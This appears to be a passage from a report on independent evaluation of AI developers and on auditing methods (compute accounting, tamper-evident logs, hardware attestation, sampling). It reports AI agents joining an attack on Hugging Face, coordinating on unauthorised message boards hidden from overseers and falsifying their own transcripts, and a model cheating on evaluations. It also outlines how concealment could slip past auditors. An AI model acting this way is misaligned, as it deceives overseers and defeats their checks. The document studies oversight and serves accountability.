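Anthropic then tried writing its own argument that a risk was low and asking METR to criticise it. For the first review, in October 2025, METR (2025) received internal documents and written answers to its questions, and interviewed key employees. METR judged that Anthropic had good reasons for most of what it removed from the public version and had marked the gaps accurately. For a similar report on the model Claude Opus 4.6, METR (2026) again read the unredacted text.

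A reviewer who has both the redacted and unredacted copies can tell whether the company has blacked out something inconvenient. But the company still chooses the argument and most of the evidence, so the reviewer may never learn of a fact it left out of both.

In February 2026, Anthropic argued that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from its models automating research. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) concluded that the company's report did not adequately support this claim. Despite this unfavourable review, Anthropic gave METR much deeper access five months later.

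### Four developers and a silent way out

In early 2026 METR examined whether AI agents working inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could start running without human knowledge or permission. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), published in May, concluded that they plausibly could on a small scale, but could not yet make such an operation hard to shut down.

Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their raw chains of thought (the unedited reasoning a model writes before it answers). The companies also shared non-public information about how they used and monitored AI internally. METR wrote a private report for each company, and the company decided which non-public facts METR could use in the public one. The companies had no right to approve the public report, but they received a draft a week before publication, and METR made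 minor corrections and additions in response.

As a further protection, any company could withdraw silently at any point before it approved its non-public information for publication. A company that disliked its private report could therefore have left without the public knowing it had taken part, so readers can't tell whether any companies started besides the four that finished.

METR depends on good relationships with developers and was asking them to join an untried process, so it offered them this option. The concession may have been reasonable for a first attempt. METR tentatively plans to repeat the exercise, and if one of the four is missing next time, readers will notice, though they may not learn why.

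### OpenAI's approval of the GPT-5.6 Sol evaluation

The next month METR published an evaluation of a single model, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, on stricter terms. OpenAI gave METR the final checkpoint and a "railfree" version, apparently without the usual safeguards. METR could also read the model's raw reasoning, and OpenAI updated some of its answers from the earlier four-company exercise. In return, OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to review and approve METR's post before publication.

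METR said it had an informal understanding that OpenAI would check only for confidential material, and that the review did not change its conclusions or tone. The published post gives this some support because it reports that the model cheated on METR's tests more often than any public model METR had evaluated with the same tools. The cheating made the main measurement almost useless. METR estimated that the model could complete tasks that take a skilled person about 11 hours if cheating counted as failure, but more than 270 hours if it counted as success.

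OpenAI had the legal right to block any of METR's conclusions about risk that relied on non-public information. METR warned readers not to treat its evaluation as "robust formal oversight or accountability". A company's promise about how it will use a veto is a weaker safeguard than giving it no veto, particularly when the findings are bad enough to delay a release.

OpenAI had also told METR about some internal incidents, and METR took this as a reassuring sign that the company could catch seriously misaligned behaviour. But when the post appeared on 26 June, the OpenAI leaders responsible for incident response had not yet understood the significance of the messages the company's agents were exchanging. An evaluator who relies on a company's incident reports learns only of incidents that the company has recognised and chosen to disclose.

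### Six days at OpenAI

On 29 July OpenAI agreed to let three outsiders investigate the attack on Hugging Face. Two came from METR and one from Redwood Research, another nonprofit that studies AI safety. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes the terms they worked under in unusual detail.

They had seven questions to answer:

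1. Which models took part, and were they in internal use or only under test?
2. What instructions did the agents receive?
3. What did the agents do, and in what order?
4. How did they reason, and how did their reasoning change?
5. Did they try to conceal their actions?
6. How far did they work together?
7. Did the hacking test itself encourage the bad behaviour?

Six of these questions resembled ones METR had proposed for such investigations in general. OpenAI asked for the seventh. It gave the company a chance to put some of the blame on the test, but it was a fair question, because the test's creators estimated that the agents couldn't complete 30–40% of the tasks in the permitted way.

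The agreement left out whether the attack belonged to a wider pattern, whether the agents would have done worse in other circumstances and how training had produced the behaviour. It also excluded OpenAI's safeguards, internal investigation and plans to fix the problem. OpenAI set the period as 26 June to 13 July, although its agents had used unauthorised message boards since May and were still inside some of its own systems after 13 July.

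OpenAI originally planned for the investigators to spend two days at its offices. On that visit and the next, they worked with about 285 transcripts, step-by-step records of what individual agents thought and did. OpenAI said its staff had assembled these by searching for signs of the intrusion. This selection would suit a study of how the agents broke in, but it could miss agents that had used the message board without attacking anyone.

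Reuters reported that the investigators pointed out gaps in the data and received a more complete set only on their third visit. This time OpenAI searched for every agent in the test that had used the main message board between 7 and 13 July, and found 1,196 transcripts. Including the earlier set, the investigators then had about 1,300 transcripts. They also had 1.2 million entries from the board, many of them fragments of larger files.

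The evaluators had both the message board's posts and the agents' transcripts, so they could check one against the other. They picked 100 messages at random, looked for the transcript of the agent that wrote each one, and estimated that the transcripts covered a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the message board that week. OpenAI had supplied both sources, so the check could not reveal anything missing from both, but it was much better evidence of how complete the transcripts were than the company's word.

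The two days had become six, but the investigators still lacked some of the access they wanted. They could not question the internal model behind about 95% of the agents, and OpenAI said it had blocked its own researchers from accessing that model too. The investigators could request data from OpenAI's systems but not search the systems themselves. They spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers, whom they describe as forthcoming.

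The investigators also had far too much to read. Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens, so they handed most of the analysis to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. These agents made errors that the investigators did not notice for some time, and sometimes adopted the point of view of the agent they were examining. The investigators did not catch any of them lying, but said they couldn't rule it out. They estimated that they used about $400,000 worth of computing, which OpenAI provided free. They took no other payment, in line with METR's standard policy.

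OpenAI agreed at the start that the investigators could publish the general scope and terms of their work, and that it could redact any other non-public information. According to a note in the report, OpenAI removed some context about how the internal model was trained and used. After feedback from OpenAI, the investigators corrected the report and changed some of its structure, emphasis, clarity and tone. OpenAI's review in June had not affected METR's tone.

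### How good was the investigation?

The investigators stand by their findings and say that OpenAI removed nothing else important to their conclusions. They praised the access they eventually received and called the exercise an excellent precedent. But METR and Redwood told Reuters that they had worried about deterring developers from inviting outsiders in after serious incidents, and that this worry shaped their judgement calls in drafting, editing and redacting the report.

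Critics thought three people and six days were far too little for an incident of this size. They objected that OpenAI had set the questions and dates, and that the investigators had used a model implicated in the attack to analyse it. Some said no other industry would call such a report independent, because the company could edit out what it disliked and decline to invite the same people again. Mother Jones's *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) adds that Ryan Greenblatt, the investigator from Redwood, conceded on X that researchers lack good ways to understand what many cooperating agents are doing. The magazine's parent organisation is suing OpenAI.

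The critics are right about the terms of the agreement, though most of their evidence comes from the investigators' own account of those terms. The report was not a whitewash, since it found that about 700 agents had joined the attack and that some had learned to falsify parts of their own transcripts. It also described the instructions the agents had received, which OpenAI's own report had left out. But these findings concern the agents. The agreement excluded most questions about OpenAI's own conduct, so the report cannot show whether the company's managers concealed anything.

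### The evaluators' conditions

On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for embedded evaluators, whose staff would work inside a developer and have access to its internal systems. He said they should be able to publish their key findings "without editorial control". Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same, and days later OpenAI said that assessors should have "editorial independence".

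The evaluators replied with an open letter on 18 September. In the letter, *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), the AI Evaluator Forum asks developers to use evaluators who control their own reports and disclose their conflicts of interest. It says a developer should not own or govern its evaluator, do other significant business with it or make any payment depend on the findings. The Forum wants several evaluation organisations inside each company, covering different risks and free to say where they disagree with each other or with the company's staff. It also wants evaluators to publish their methods, the access they received and the general terms of their contracts.

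More than 200 researchers have signed, including Geoffrey Hinton, according to Reuters, which adds that the letter also calls for protection from retaliation.

Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, doubts that the Forum's members meet the first condition. He writes that the same donors fund many of the twelve organisations and that the same people move between them and the industry. The chief executive of one, Guidelight, used to advise OpenAI on policy and ethics. Such ties don't show that anyone has softened a finding. Evaluators with experience inside a developer may know better where to look, but they could also have to accuse former colleagues.

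In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (2026), Bak-Coleman criticizes the Forum's written standard on independence. He says its check on employment overlooks recent jobs, past consulting and pending job offers, and that it lets donors hold undisclosed stakes in AI companies. The Forum could fix those gaps by rewriting the standard. He also argues that the standard cannot stop an evaluator from worrying about whether the company will invite her back. No rule that evaluators write for themselves could prevent that worry, because the company controls the invitation.

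### The October negotiations

The companies' public promises were more generous than their negotiating positions. Two people familiar with the talks told Reuters that as late as 5 October both Anthropic and OpenAI were seeking strict control over what embedded evaluators could publish. The companies feared that evaluators might carry trade secrets to rivals. They discussed having employees watch the evaluators work and barring anyone embedded at one developer from working at another at the same time.

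This fear is reasonable, but a fact can be both a trade secret and evidence of danger. For instance, how a company trained a model may explain why the model deceives people, and the company would have a respectable reason to remove that explanation.

Anthropic said that Reuters's account did not accurately describe all its discussions. It said that evaluators it had worked with before would control their methods, conclusions and publications, but that it reserved the right to comment on and approve reports from new ones. OpenAI said that it would redact confidential information but did not want approval over whole reports, and that evaluators could disclose whether it had made major redactions. Reuters had seen a contract in which one developer barred an evaluator from publishing confidential information without the developer's consent.

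Rumman Chowdhury, a former US science envoy for AI, told Reuters that evaluators have privileged access and "know that it comes at a cost". Anthropic's position had begun to shift by 8 October, according to one person familiar with the talks.

### Anthropic's three tiers

A week later Anthropic announced three tiers of access, which Reuters described.

| Tier | Access | Publication | Evaluator |
|---|---|---|---|
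| First | A narrow question | Only with Anthropic's approval | SecureBio |
| Second | More information | No approval needed; Anthropic may redact, and the evaluator may object publicly | None announced |
| Third | Close to an employee's | Much the same as the second tier | METR |

Six METR employees have Anthropic computers, office space and roughly the same access as the company's own risk assessment teams. Anthropic has also encouraged its staff to share information with them as they would with colleagues, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. METR can publish its assessments of risks, incidents and safety practices without prior approval, and redactions are limited to certain categories, including customer data, legally privileged information and some details of model architecture (CNA, *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access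 to its models*). If METR thinks a redaction is unjustified, it can say so publicly and describe the kind of information removed, but it cannot reveal the information itself.

These are the best publication terms any developer is publicly known to have given an evaluator with this much access. The exception for legal privilege is the most likely to cause trouble, because METR might have to reconstruct an incident from the underlying logs if Anthropic's lawyers ran the investigation.

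The lowest tier is further from what Amodei promised. SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological threats, is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. It needs Anthropic's permission to publish, although SecureBio says its policy is to publish an independent report beside the company's so that nobody takes its findings out of context. Requiring permission makes more sense here than elsewhere, because a careless sentence could help somebody build a weapon. But the reviewers are also writing about a company that has said it will consider giving them more access after the review.

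Anthropic compared METR to the inspectors whom regulators station inside large banks. Those inspectors have legal authority, and a bank can't remove them. Anthropic could end METR's access or change the tiers, although it would have to do so publicly.

### OpenAI's pilot and its November contracts

OpenAI tried out embedded evaluation from 21 July to 11 August, with METR and Redwood each sending one researcher to test the system OpenAI uses to monitor its own agents. Anthropic had let a METR employee do similar work for three weeks earlier in the year, according to METR's list of its projects.

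The two researchers could read OpenAI's internal code and documents and speak to some of its technical staff. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that OpenAI employees accompanied them on site and that the researchers worked on company devices that never left the building. The researchers gave OpenAI a private 61-page report but agreed to publish only a broad summary, which appeared in October. OpenAI could redact the summary too, and this time METR and Redwood could not independently disclose what it had redacted.

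A company has good reason to keep a detailed list of weaknesses in its defences secret. UA.News' *Evaluators find vulnerabilities in OpenAI monitoring system* reports that METR and Redwood never intended the pilot to show the public the whole system, and that they expect later evaluations to be more open. Stopping them from disclosing that a redaction exists is harder to justify, since that alone would help no attacker. An escort can also discourage employees from speaking freely. In October two of the three researchers OpenAI dismissed said they believed they had lost their jobs over how they communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputes (CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026)).

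On 16 November OpenAI announced agreements with four evaluators, each on different terms. Mother Jones reports that Apollo Research will work inside the company for four months, but OpenAI will choose which employees Apollo may speak to. OpenAI can also withhold information for reasons of security, intellectual property or technical difficulty. Transluce may work only with the models, documents and researchers that OpenAI has approved in advance. Goodfire will have "deep access", a term nobody has defined. METR's work will be narrower than the full assessment it had proposed in October.

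Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of partners and points out that nobody forced OpenAI to do any of this. He finds it plausible that the agreements satisfy the White House accord. But he says they fall short of Altman's September pledge of access like an employee's, because employees don't usually need a list of approved colleagues.

### The terms side by side

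The table compares METR's five main arrangements of 2026.

| | Four-company report | GPT-5.6 Sol | Hugging Face investigation | OpenAI monitoring pilot | Anthropic's third tier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who chose the evaluator | METR ran it and companies volunteered | OpenAI | OpenAI | OpenAI | Anthropic |
| Scope | Risk from agents inside the companies | One model, mainly its abilities | Seven questions about one attack | One monitoring system | Risks, incidents and safety practices |
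| Time | A four-week window | Before release | Six days in three visits | Three weeks | Continuing |
| Data | Best internal models, raw reasoning and non-public answers | Two versions of the model, raw reasoning and written answers | About 1,300 transcripts and 1.2 million board entries | Internal code and documents | Roughly what Anthropic's risk teams see |
| Staff contact | Staff who worked on the exercise | Mainly written answers | Nine researchers | Some technical staff, with escorts on site | Staff encouraged to share information |
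| Right to publish | Yes, without approval | Only with approval | Yes, after redaction | A broad summary | Yes, without approval |
| Company's right to redact | Any non-public fact about itself | Could block anything based on non-public facts | Anything non-public except scope and terms | Sensitive information, with no right for METR to disclose the redactions | Limited categories, open to public challenge |
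| Payment | None, under METR's usual policy | None, under METR's usual policy | None, apart from free computing | None, under METR's usual policy | None, under METR's usual policy |

The researchers who read OpenAI's code could tell the public much less than the investigators who saw only transcripts and messages. Anthropic's third tier is the first of these arrangements to offer both greater access and greater freedom to publish, so METR's reports under it will be better evidence of how the terms work in practice than Anthropic's announcement.

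METR can refuse fees because it has donors. It reported in August that they had committed around $71 million in six months. Smaller evaluators may not be able to afford to refuse fees, and Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, told CNBC that the field still needs "a viable business model".

### How to read a redaction statement

A redaction statement is an evaluator's short note on whether the company removed anything important to the conclusions. The one on the Hugging Face report says that OpenAI removed nothing of that kind, except where the text notes otherwise.

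Suppose an evaluator writes a report on Larkfield, and the company asks her to remove six facts. Four are customers' names, which don't affect her conclusions, so she deletes them without comment. The fifth is a detail of how Larkfield trained the model, and she and the company agree on a sentence telling readers that a training detail is missing. The sixth is the number of times agents deleted their own logs. Her main conclusion depends on that number, but Larkfield won't let her even hint at it. She can still qualify her conclusion by writing that Larkfield removed something important that the report does not describe.

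A qualified statement would embarrass Larkfield and prompt questions from its board, so the company has a reason to give way. This works only if the contract lets the evaluator publish the statement whatever its conclusions. The terms of OpenAI's summer pilot would have barred her from publishing it.

An evaluator's statement that a company removed nothing important from her draft is easy to misread, because it covers only what the company cut. If Larkfield had never given its evaluator the logs, she could still truthfully make that statement. The investigators at OpenAI could probably have made it too after their second visit, when they had 285 transcripts that OpenAI had selected and had not yet seen most of the others.

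The evaluator also decides what counts as important. METR acknowledges that companies removed interesting details from its four-company report without triggering a warning, because METR did not consider those details highly relevant to its conclusions about risk. Another evaluator might have judged their relevance differently. Changes of emphasis or tone may not count as redactions.

No statement can show what the evaluator decided not to write. In the four-company report, METR says it sometimes left out an unflattering claim that was neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant, and that it avoided inviting comparisons between companies. It set a fairly high bar for objecting to redactions, partly to protect its relationships. A careful author would also drop a claim she couldn't defend, so outsiders can't tell whether an omission reflects care or a wish to be invited back, and METR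 may not always be able to either. A reader commenting on the report's summary wrote that the evaluator needs the relationship more than the company needs the evaluation.

Evaluators could make the statement more useful by listing what they asked for and did not get. METR proposed something close to this on 14 October, when it asked developers to permit private interviews with staff, timely publication, and openness about redactions and limits on access. The list would still omit anything the evaluator didn't know to request.

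### When a government closes access

A developer may also refuse access because its government tells it to. In September Anthropic declined to let the UK AI Security Institute test Claude Mythos 5.1 before release, although it had worked with the institute before. *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* (Ticong, 2026), citing the *Financial Times*, reports that the decision caused concern in the British government.

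Until 11 October, the Trump administration blocked American developers from giving the British institute early access to their models. If the block already applied to Mythos 5.1, Anthropic may have had little choice. An overseer who finds a familiar evaluator missing from a safety report should therefore ask who decided to exclude it before treating the absence as a sign of concealment.

The effect on the public is similar either way, because the institute can't look for a dangerous ability in a model it hasn't received. A government might have security reasons for keeping a powerful model at home, but it can also cite those reasons to protect its own companies from foreign scrutiny. The European Union is less exposed to this risk, at least on paper, because the Commission can evaluate models itself. The Future of Life Institute welcomed provisions that could give the Commission's evaluators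 every level of access that a developer gives its own employees. A company could still keep a model out of Europe, or use it only internally and dispute that the rules apply.

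## Checking that nothing has been left out

An evaluator with an employee's access to a developer's systems can test every model she knows about, but there may be others she doesn't know about. The same problem arises with training runs and incidents.

Financial auditors work in two directions. They check that recorded sales are real by picking entries from the accounts and looking for the invoices. They check that the accounts are complete by starting from something outside them, such as the warehouse's delivery notes, and looking for the matching entries. An AI auditor who samples Larkfield's incident tickets is working in the first direction, so she will never find an incident that has no ticket. For the second, she needs a starting point that Larkfield's managers didn't write. United Nations weapons inspectors in Iraq spent much of the 1990s looking for such starting points.

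### The account that did not balance

After the 1991 Gulf War, the UN Security Council ordered Iraq to declare its chemical and biological weapons and long-range missiles, and to destroy them under supervision. The Council set up the United Nations Special Commission, or UNSCOM, to check the declarations. Iraq declared some weapons, hid others, and claimed it had done only basic research on biological weapons.

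The inspectors relied heavily on what they called a material balance, a check that the amount Iraq had imported or made equalled the amount it had used, destroyed or kept. UNSCOM (1999) described this as the "cornerstone" of its work.

The method worked best when an outsider supplied one side of the account. Iraq had imported 819 long-range missiles, and the supplier gave the inspectors delivery records and engine serial numbers. The inspectors could then dig up and identify the remains of missiles that Iraq said it had destroyed. By November 1997 they had accounted for 817 of the 819.

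They also asked about growth media, the nutrients in which laboratories grow bacteria. In April 1995 UNSCOM (1995) reported that Iraq had imported nearly 39 tonnes in 1988. Iraq said the media were for hospital tests, but its hospitals used less than 200 kilograms a year, so the purchase would have lasted almost two centuries, and the manufacturer guaranteed the media for only four or five years. Hospitals also need small packets, because opened media spoil quickly, but Iraq's media had arrived in drums of 25 to 100 kilograms.

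Inspectors found about 22 tonnes of the growth media still in storage. Iraq said it had sent the other 17 tonnes to regional hospitals, and that rioters had destroyed it there along with the paperwork. It produced delivery records, then admitted that it had "recreated" them. UNSCOM concluded there was a high risk that Iraq had used the media to make biological weapons.

On 1 July 1995 Iraq admitted that it had produced biological agents for an offensive programme, but denied putting them into weapons. Five weeks later Hussein Kamel, Saddam Hussein's son-in-law, who had run the weapons programmes for long periods, fled to Jordan. On 17 August Iraq admitted filling 166 bombs and 25 missile warheads with biological agents. Three days later, officials directed the inspectors to a farm they said belonged to Kamel. The inspectors found boxes containing more than half a million pages of documents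 in a locked chicken house there (UNSCOM, 1995).

Iraq made its first admission before Kamel defected, though his defection brought out much of the detail. The missing media probably contributed to that admission, but Iraq also hoped to persuade the Security Council to lift sanctions.

Iraq said Kamel had hidden the information without its other leaders' knowledge. UNSCOM later concluded that a high-level committee that included Deputy Prime Minister Tariq Aziz had decided in 1991 to declare only some of the weapons. UNSCOM believed that the Special Security Organization directed the concealment and that the Special Republican Guard helped to move and hide material. One Guard officer had kept missile production equipment at a private villa near Baghdad for about eight months. Iraq also said that ten vehicles had carried missile parts to a remote site in July 1991, but aerial photographs from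 that period showed more than 100 vehicles there.

### A perfect balance and an innocent gap

Iraq sometimes made its accounts balance by inventing numbers. It declared acquiring 1,500 kilograms of peptone, one of the growth media. It said it had used 45 kilograms, lost 705 and had 750 left, which adds up exactly. Iraq blamed most of the loss on thieves who had broken into a school where staff were storing the media. UNSCOM had reason to believe there had been no theft, and thought somebody had chosen the figure of 705 to make the account balance. Iraq also exaggerated the number of missiles it had secretly destroyed, apparently to conceal undeclared tests and its efforts to build its own missiles.

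An auditor should therefore be suspicious of an account that balances perfectly when the company's other records are poor, and should ask which figures came from outside the company. When UNSCOM tried to account for Iraq's growth media, it considered the import figures the only reliable ones in the calculation, yet it later learned of orders that Iraq had not declared.

But a gap does not prove that anyone is still hiding something. In 1998 Iraq insisted that it had no banned weapons left and told UNSCOM to prove otherwise or declare the work finished. UNSCOM replied that Iraq had to supply the evidence because it controlled the most important information. That was reasonable, particularly after four years of false declarations. In 2004, however, the Iraq Survey Group, which searched the country after the American-led invasion, judged that Iraq had destroyed its undeclared chemical weapons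 in 1991. Arms Control Today reported the same finding for the biological stockpile.

Iraq destroyed chemical weapons in secret and said it had kept no written or visual records. When it later said truthfully that it had no chemical stockpile, it couldn't prove this. A developer that deletes its logs could likewise be unable to prove a true account. An overseer who finds a gap in the account can refuse to certify it and can investigate further, but she shouldn't say what is missing until she has found it.

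The inspections also gave Iraq a legitimate grievance. According to the Arms Control Association, newspapers reported in January 1999 that information gathered through UNSCOM had helped the United States choose targets for its air strikes the month before. The American government confirmed that it had installed listening equipment at UNSCOM's request and said that UN resolutions called for such help. AI developers have a similar fear about embedded evaluators.

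### Adding up the computing

Computing power is the closest thing an AI developer has to growth media. Training a large model takes many weeks on thousands of specialised chips, called accelerators. Other companies make the chips and often own the data centres, so an auditor can get some of her figures from them instead of from the developer.

In compute accounting, the auditor works out how much computing the company's chips could have done, adds up the computing used by the jobs the company declares, and compares the two. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) describe this method in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*. They designed it for governments that don't trust each other, but a regulator could use much of it on a company.

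Suppose Larkfield has 100,000 accelerators, each capable of 10¹⁵ operations a second. Chips rarely reach their maximum, because they spend time waiting for data and for each other, so the auditor assumes that they achieve 40% of it. Thirty days contain 2,592,000 seconds. The total for the month is then:

100,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.40 × 2,592,000 ≈ 1.04 × 10²⁶ operations

If Larkfield's declared jobs add up to 95% of this, the missing 5% is about 5 × 10²⁴ operations. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI computing, estimates that OpenAI used about 2.1 × 10²⁵ operations to train GPT-4, its leading model in 2023. The missing 5% is roughly a quarter of that, or the work of 5,000 of Larkfield's chips running all month on something that is not on the list.

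If a new flagship model needs most of Larkfield's chips for three months, training one would take about 60 times as much computing as this gap allows. Larkfield therefore couldn't have trained one inside the gap, but it could have trained a smaller model. If the same gap appeared every month, Larkfield could train a model on GPT-4's scale in four months. That model would probably be more capable than GPT-4, because developers have found better methods since 2023.

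Retraining an existing model takes far less computation. As a rule of thumb, training takes about six operations per active parameter (the numbers the model uses to process each token) per token of text. Retraining a model with 100 billion active parameters on a billion tokens would take about 6 × 10²⁰ operations. That might be enough to remove its safeguards, and the gap is large enough for more than 8,000 such jobs.

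The gap could also hide almost any amount of misbehaviour by agents. Running a model takes about two operations per active parameter for each token, or 2 × 10¹¹ for this model. Investigators received roughly 1,300 transcripts from OpenAI after the Hugging Face attack. If that many agents each processed ten million tokens, they would need about 2.6 × 10²¹ operations, or 0.05% of the gap. The rule leaves out some of the computation needed for long texts, but even a figure a hundred times higher would fit easily within Larkfield's missing 5%. The auditor will therefore need logs to find incidents, though compute accounting can help to find undeclared training.

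### Innocent reasons for a gap

Larkfield's entire gap depends on the assumption that its chips achieved 40% of their maximum. If they achieved 38%, they did 5% less work than the auditor calculated, and nothing is missing.

Another harmless cause is recomputation, in which chips repeat some calculations during training because storing the results would take too much memory. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) gives the example of a company that declares a run of 10²⁵ operations when its chips performed 1.5 × 10²⁵. The difference is 5 × 10²⁴, so one such run would explain all of Larkfield's gap. Chips also break down, crashed jobs lose work that staff have to repeat, and researchers run small experiments without recording them.

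A dishonest company could use any of these explanations too. To test one, the auditor can rerun part of the declared job on computers she trusts and see how much repetition it needs. She can also count the hours each chip was busy instead of the operations it performed, so she doesn't have to guess how efficiently the chips ran. But then she has to check that a job labelled as a routine experiment was one, since the company could account for every hour and still hide a training run under a false label.

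Baker and colleagues suggest equipment that would let her rely less on the company's figures. Power meters could show how hard the chips were working. Network taps could copy the data passing between chips, which must exchange a lot of it when thousands of them train one model. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes adding a special processor that would issue a receipt for each job and confirm when chips had been idle or switched off.

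None of this equipment covers a data centre the auditor has never heard of. Chip makers' sales records and cloud companies' bills would help her find one, much as the missile supplier's serial numbers helped the inspectors in Iraq. Satellite pictures might reveal a large building with unusual cooling, but a company that rents chips under another firm's name would be harder to catch.

Estimates of when compute accounting will be ready vary. In June 2025 *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* rated its feasibility as medium and estimated that it needed less than a year of work. Brundage and colleagues include it in their third assurance level, which they expected no earlier than early 2027. The later date seems more realistic for an audit meant to withstand deception. Baker and colleagues still list basic problems as unsolved, including how to predict the efficiency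 and power use of a given job. Brundage co-wrote the Baker paper, so the two accounts are not fully independent.

A developer could already do a simpler version of this by giving its auditor the chip invoices, the cloud bills and the records of the program that assigns jobs to chips, so that she could look for large differences between them. Her report should state the smallest undeclared run she could have detected. If her measurements could be off by 5%, she can't rule out an undeclared run that used 5% or less of the month's computing.

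### Logs that reveal tampering

An auditor looking for incidents has to trust that nobody has altered the logs. A tamper-evident log uses hashes, short codes that change whenever someone alters the data they are computed from.

Suppose entry 41 in Larkfield's log records that an agent opened a customer's storage area. Entry 42 contains its own text and the hash of entry 41, and entry 43 contains the hash of all of entry 42. If somebody deletes the agent's name from entry 41, that entry's hash no longer matches the one stored in entry 42. If they also update the hash stored in entry 42, the hash of entry 42 no longer matches the one stored in entry 43.

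Someone could rewrite every later entry until all the hashes matched again, so Larkfield sends the newest hash to an outside party every ten minutes. The outside party cannot read the log from a hash. Months later, the auditor recalculates the hashes from the full log and compares them with the outside party's copies. If Larkfield has rewritten anything those copies cover, the hashes won't match.

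This proves that nobody has changed or removed the entries covered by the last outside copy before the audit since that copy was made. It doesn't prove that newer entries are intact, or that any entry was true. Some of the agents in the Hugging Face attack had learned to falsify parts of their transcripts, and a chain of hashes would have preserved the false versions. The program that writes the log should therefore run on a system that neither the agents nor their managers can control.

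The chain also doesn't show what nobody logged. An FBI official who marked a memorandum "Do Not File" would have left no broken link, because the memorandum would never have been logged. The auditor can partly guard against this by requiring regular entries even when nothing has happened. If a monitoring program normally writes an entry every minute and then writes none for an hour, she can ask who switched it off.

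The basic technique is mature. Major web browsers already require websites' security certificates to appear in public logs that use hashes in a similar way. Covering everything that matters inside a company running billions of agent sessions is harder. Brundage and colleagues reserve that for their highest assurance level, perhaps in late 2027, but a developer could begin sooner with incident tickets, changes to model weights and agents' connections to outside systems. These logs would be much smaller, and an auditor could then see whether a manager had relabelled a ticket the week before the audit.

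### Checking the chips themselves

Hardware attestation lets an auditor check what software a chip is running. The manufacturer builds a secret key into the chip. When the machine starts, the chip calculates a hash of the software and signs the hash with the key. The auditor checks the signature against information from the manufacturer, then compares the hash with the hash of the software she has approved.

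The approved software could be a program that logs every training job. If all 100,000 of Larkfield's chips pass the check, the auditor has good reason to believe that each was running the logging program at that moment. She can then use the program's records for the balance instead of Larkfield's list.

A successful check covers only the chips that took part. It does not show that the approved software works properly, or that the model running on it is safe. Anyone relying on the check also has to trust the manufacturer, which could have made a mistake or hidden a way around it.

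Larkfield also has its chips in its own building, so it has more opportunities to cheat than an ordinary hacker. In 2025 university researchers demonstrated an attack called TEE.fail, which used an inexpensive device connected to a server's memory to extract the secret keys used for attestation. Anyone with such a key can sign false statements. Brundage and colleagues propose taking some chips apart to look for tampering. This destroys the chips, so the auditor could check only a sample.

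Many modern chips already have the features needed for attestation, because companies use them to protect data from hackers. Proving something to an outsider who distrusts the chips' owner is much harder. Baker and colleagues expect that, until engineers make substantial progress, a determined government could get around both the features inside chips and the devices attached to them. They add that companies may have to replace older chips that can't be made secure. An auditor in 2026 can treat attestation as useful supporting evidence, but she shouldn't certify a company's honesty just because its chips passed.

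### How many records to read

Once the auditor has a list she trusts, she usually can't read all of it. Suppose Larkfield has N records, k of them contain a concealed problem, and she picks n records at random. Each problem has a chance of n/N of being in her sample, so it escapes with a chance of 1 − n/N. For her to find nothing, all k problems must escape. Her chance of finding at least one is therefore about:

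1 − (1 − n/N)ᵏ

With 10,000 records, 20 concealed problems and a sample of 500, each problem has a 95% chance of being missed. The chance of missing all 20 is 0.95²⁰, or about 36%, so she has about a 64% chance of finding at least one. The formula is slightly inexact because she doesn't pick the same record twice, but the difference is tiny here.

It also assumes that she recognises a problem when she reads about it. A manager might describe an intrusion as a misplaced password so that she doesn't. If she recognises only half of the problems she reads about, her chance falls to 40%.

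| Records read, out of 10,000 | One concealed problem | Five | Twenty | Twenty, if she recognises half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 5% | 23% | 64% | 40% |
| 1,390 | 14% | 53% | 95% | 76% |
| 2,780 | 28% | 80% | Over 99% | 95% |

She has to read about 1,390 records to have a 95% chance of finding at least one of the 20 problems if she recognises every problem she reads, and twice as many if she recognises half. If the records held only one grave secret, she would probably miss it even after reading 2,780 of them.

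She can improve her chances by sampling where problems are more likely. Suppose 2,000 of the records involve access to outside systems, and 15 of the 20 problems are among them. If she takes all 500 of her records from that group, her chance of including at least one problem rises to almost 99%. But if Larkfield's managers know which group she will choose, they can label the worst incidents so that they fall outside it. She should therefore keep her criteria secret and take part of her sample from the other records.

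Events that nobody recorded are outside N, so no sample can include them. An auditor can reduce this problem by choosing a more basic set of records. An intrusion without an incident ticket may still appear in the raw logs of what agents did, as the Medicare intrusion did at OpenAI. But if she had read 10,000 runs chosen at random from one billion, she would have had one chance in 100,000 of reading the run with the intrusion. She would do better to have a program search every run, and to read some runs herself to test how much the program misses.

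A list compiled independently by outsiders can show roughly how incomplete a developer's own list is. Suppose Larkfield records 40 intrusions, and its customers and cloud suppliers report 25, of which 20 are also on Larkfield's list. Larkfield has then recorded 80% of the intrusions that outsiders reported. If it also recorded 80% of all intrusions, the total is 50 and its list is missing ten, only five of which outsiders have reported.

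Biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake in much the same way. The estimate is reliable only if both lists are equally likely to include any given incident. An incident in which an agent misbehaves entirely inside the company may appear on neither list, so the true number is probably higher than 50.

### When hiding stops paying

An auditor who can't find everything may still discourage a company from hiding things. For a company that cares only about money, concealment stops being worthwhile when:

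chance of detection × penalty > gain from hiding

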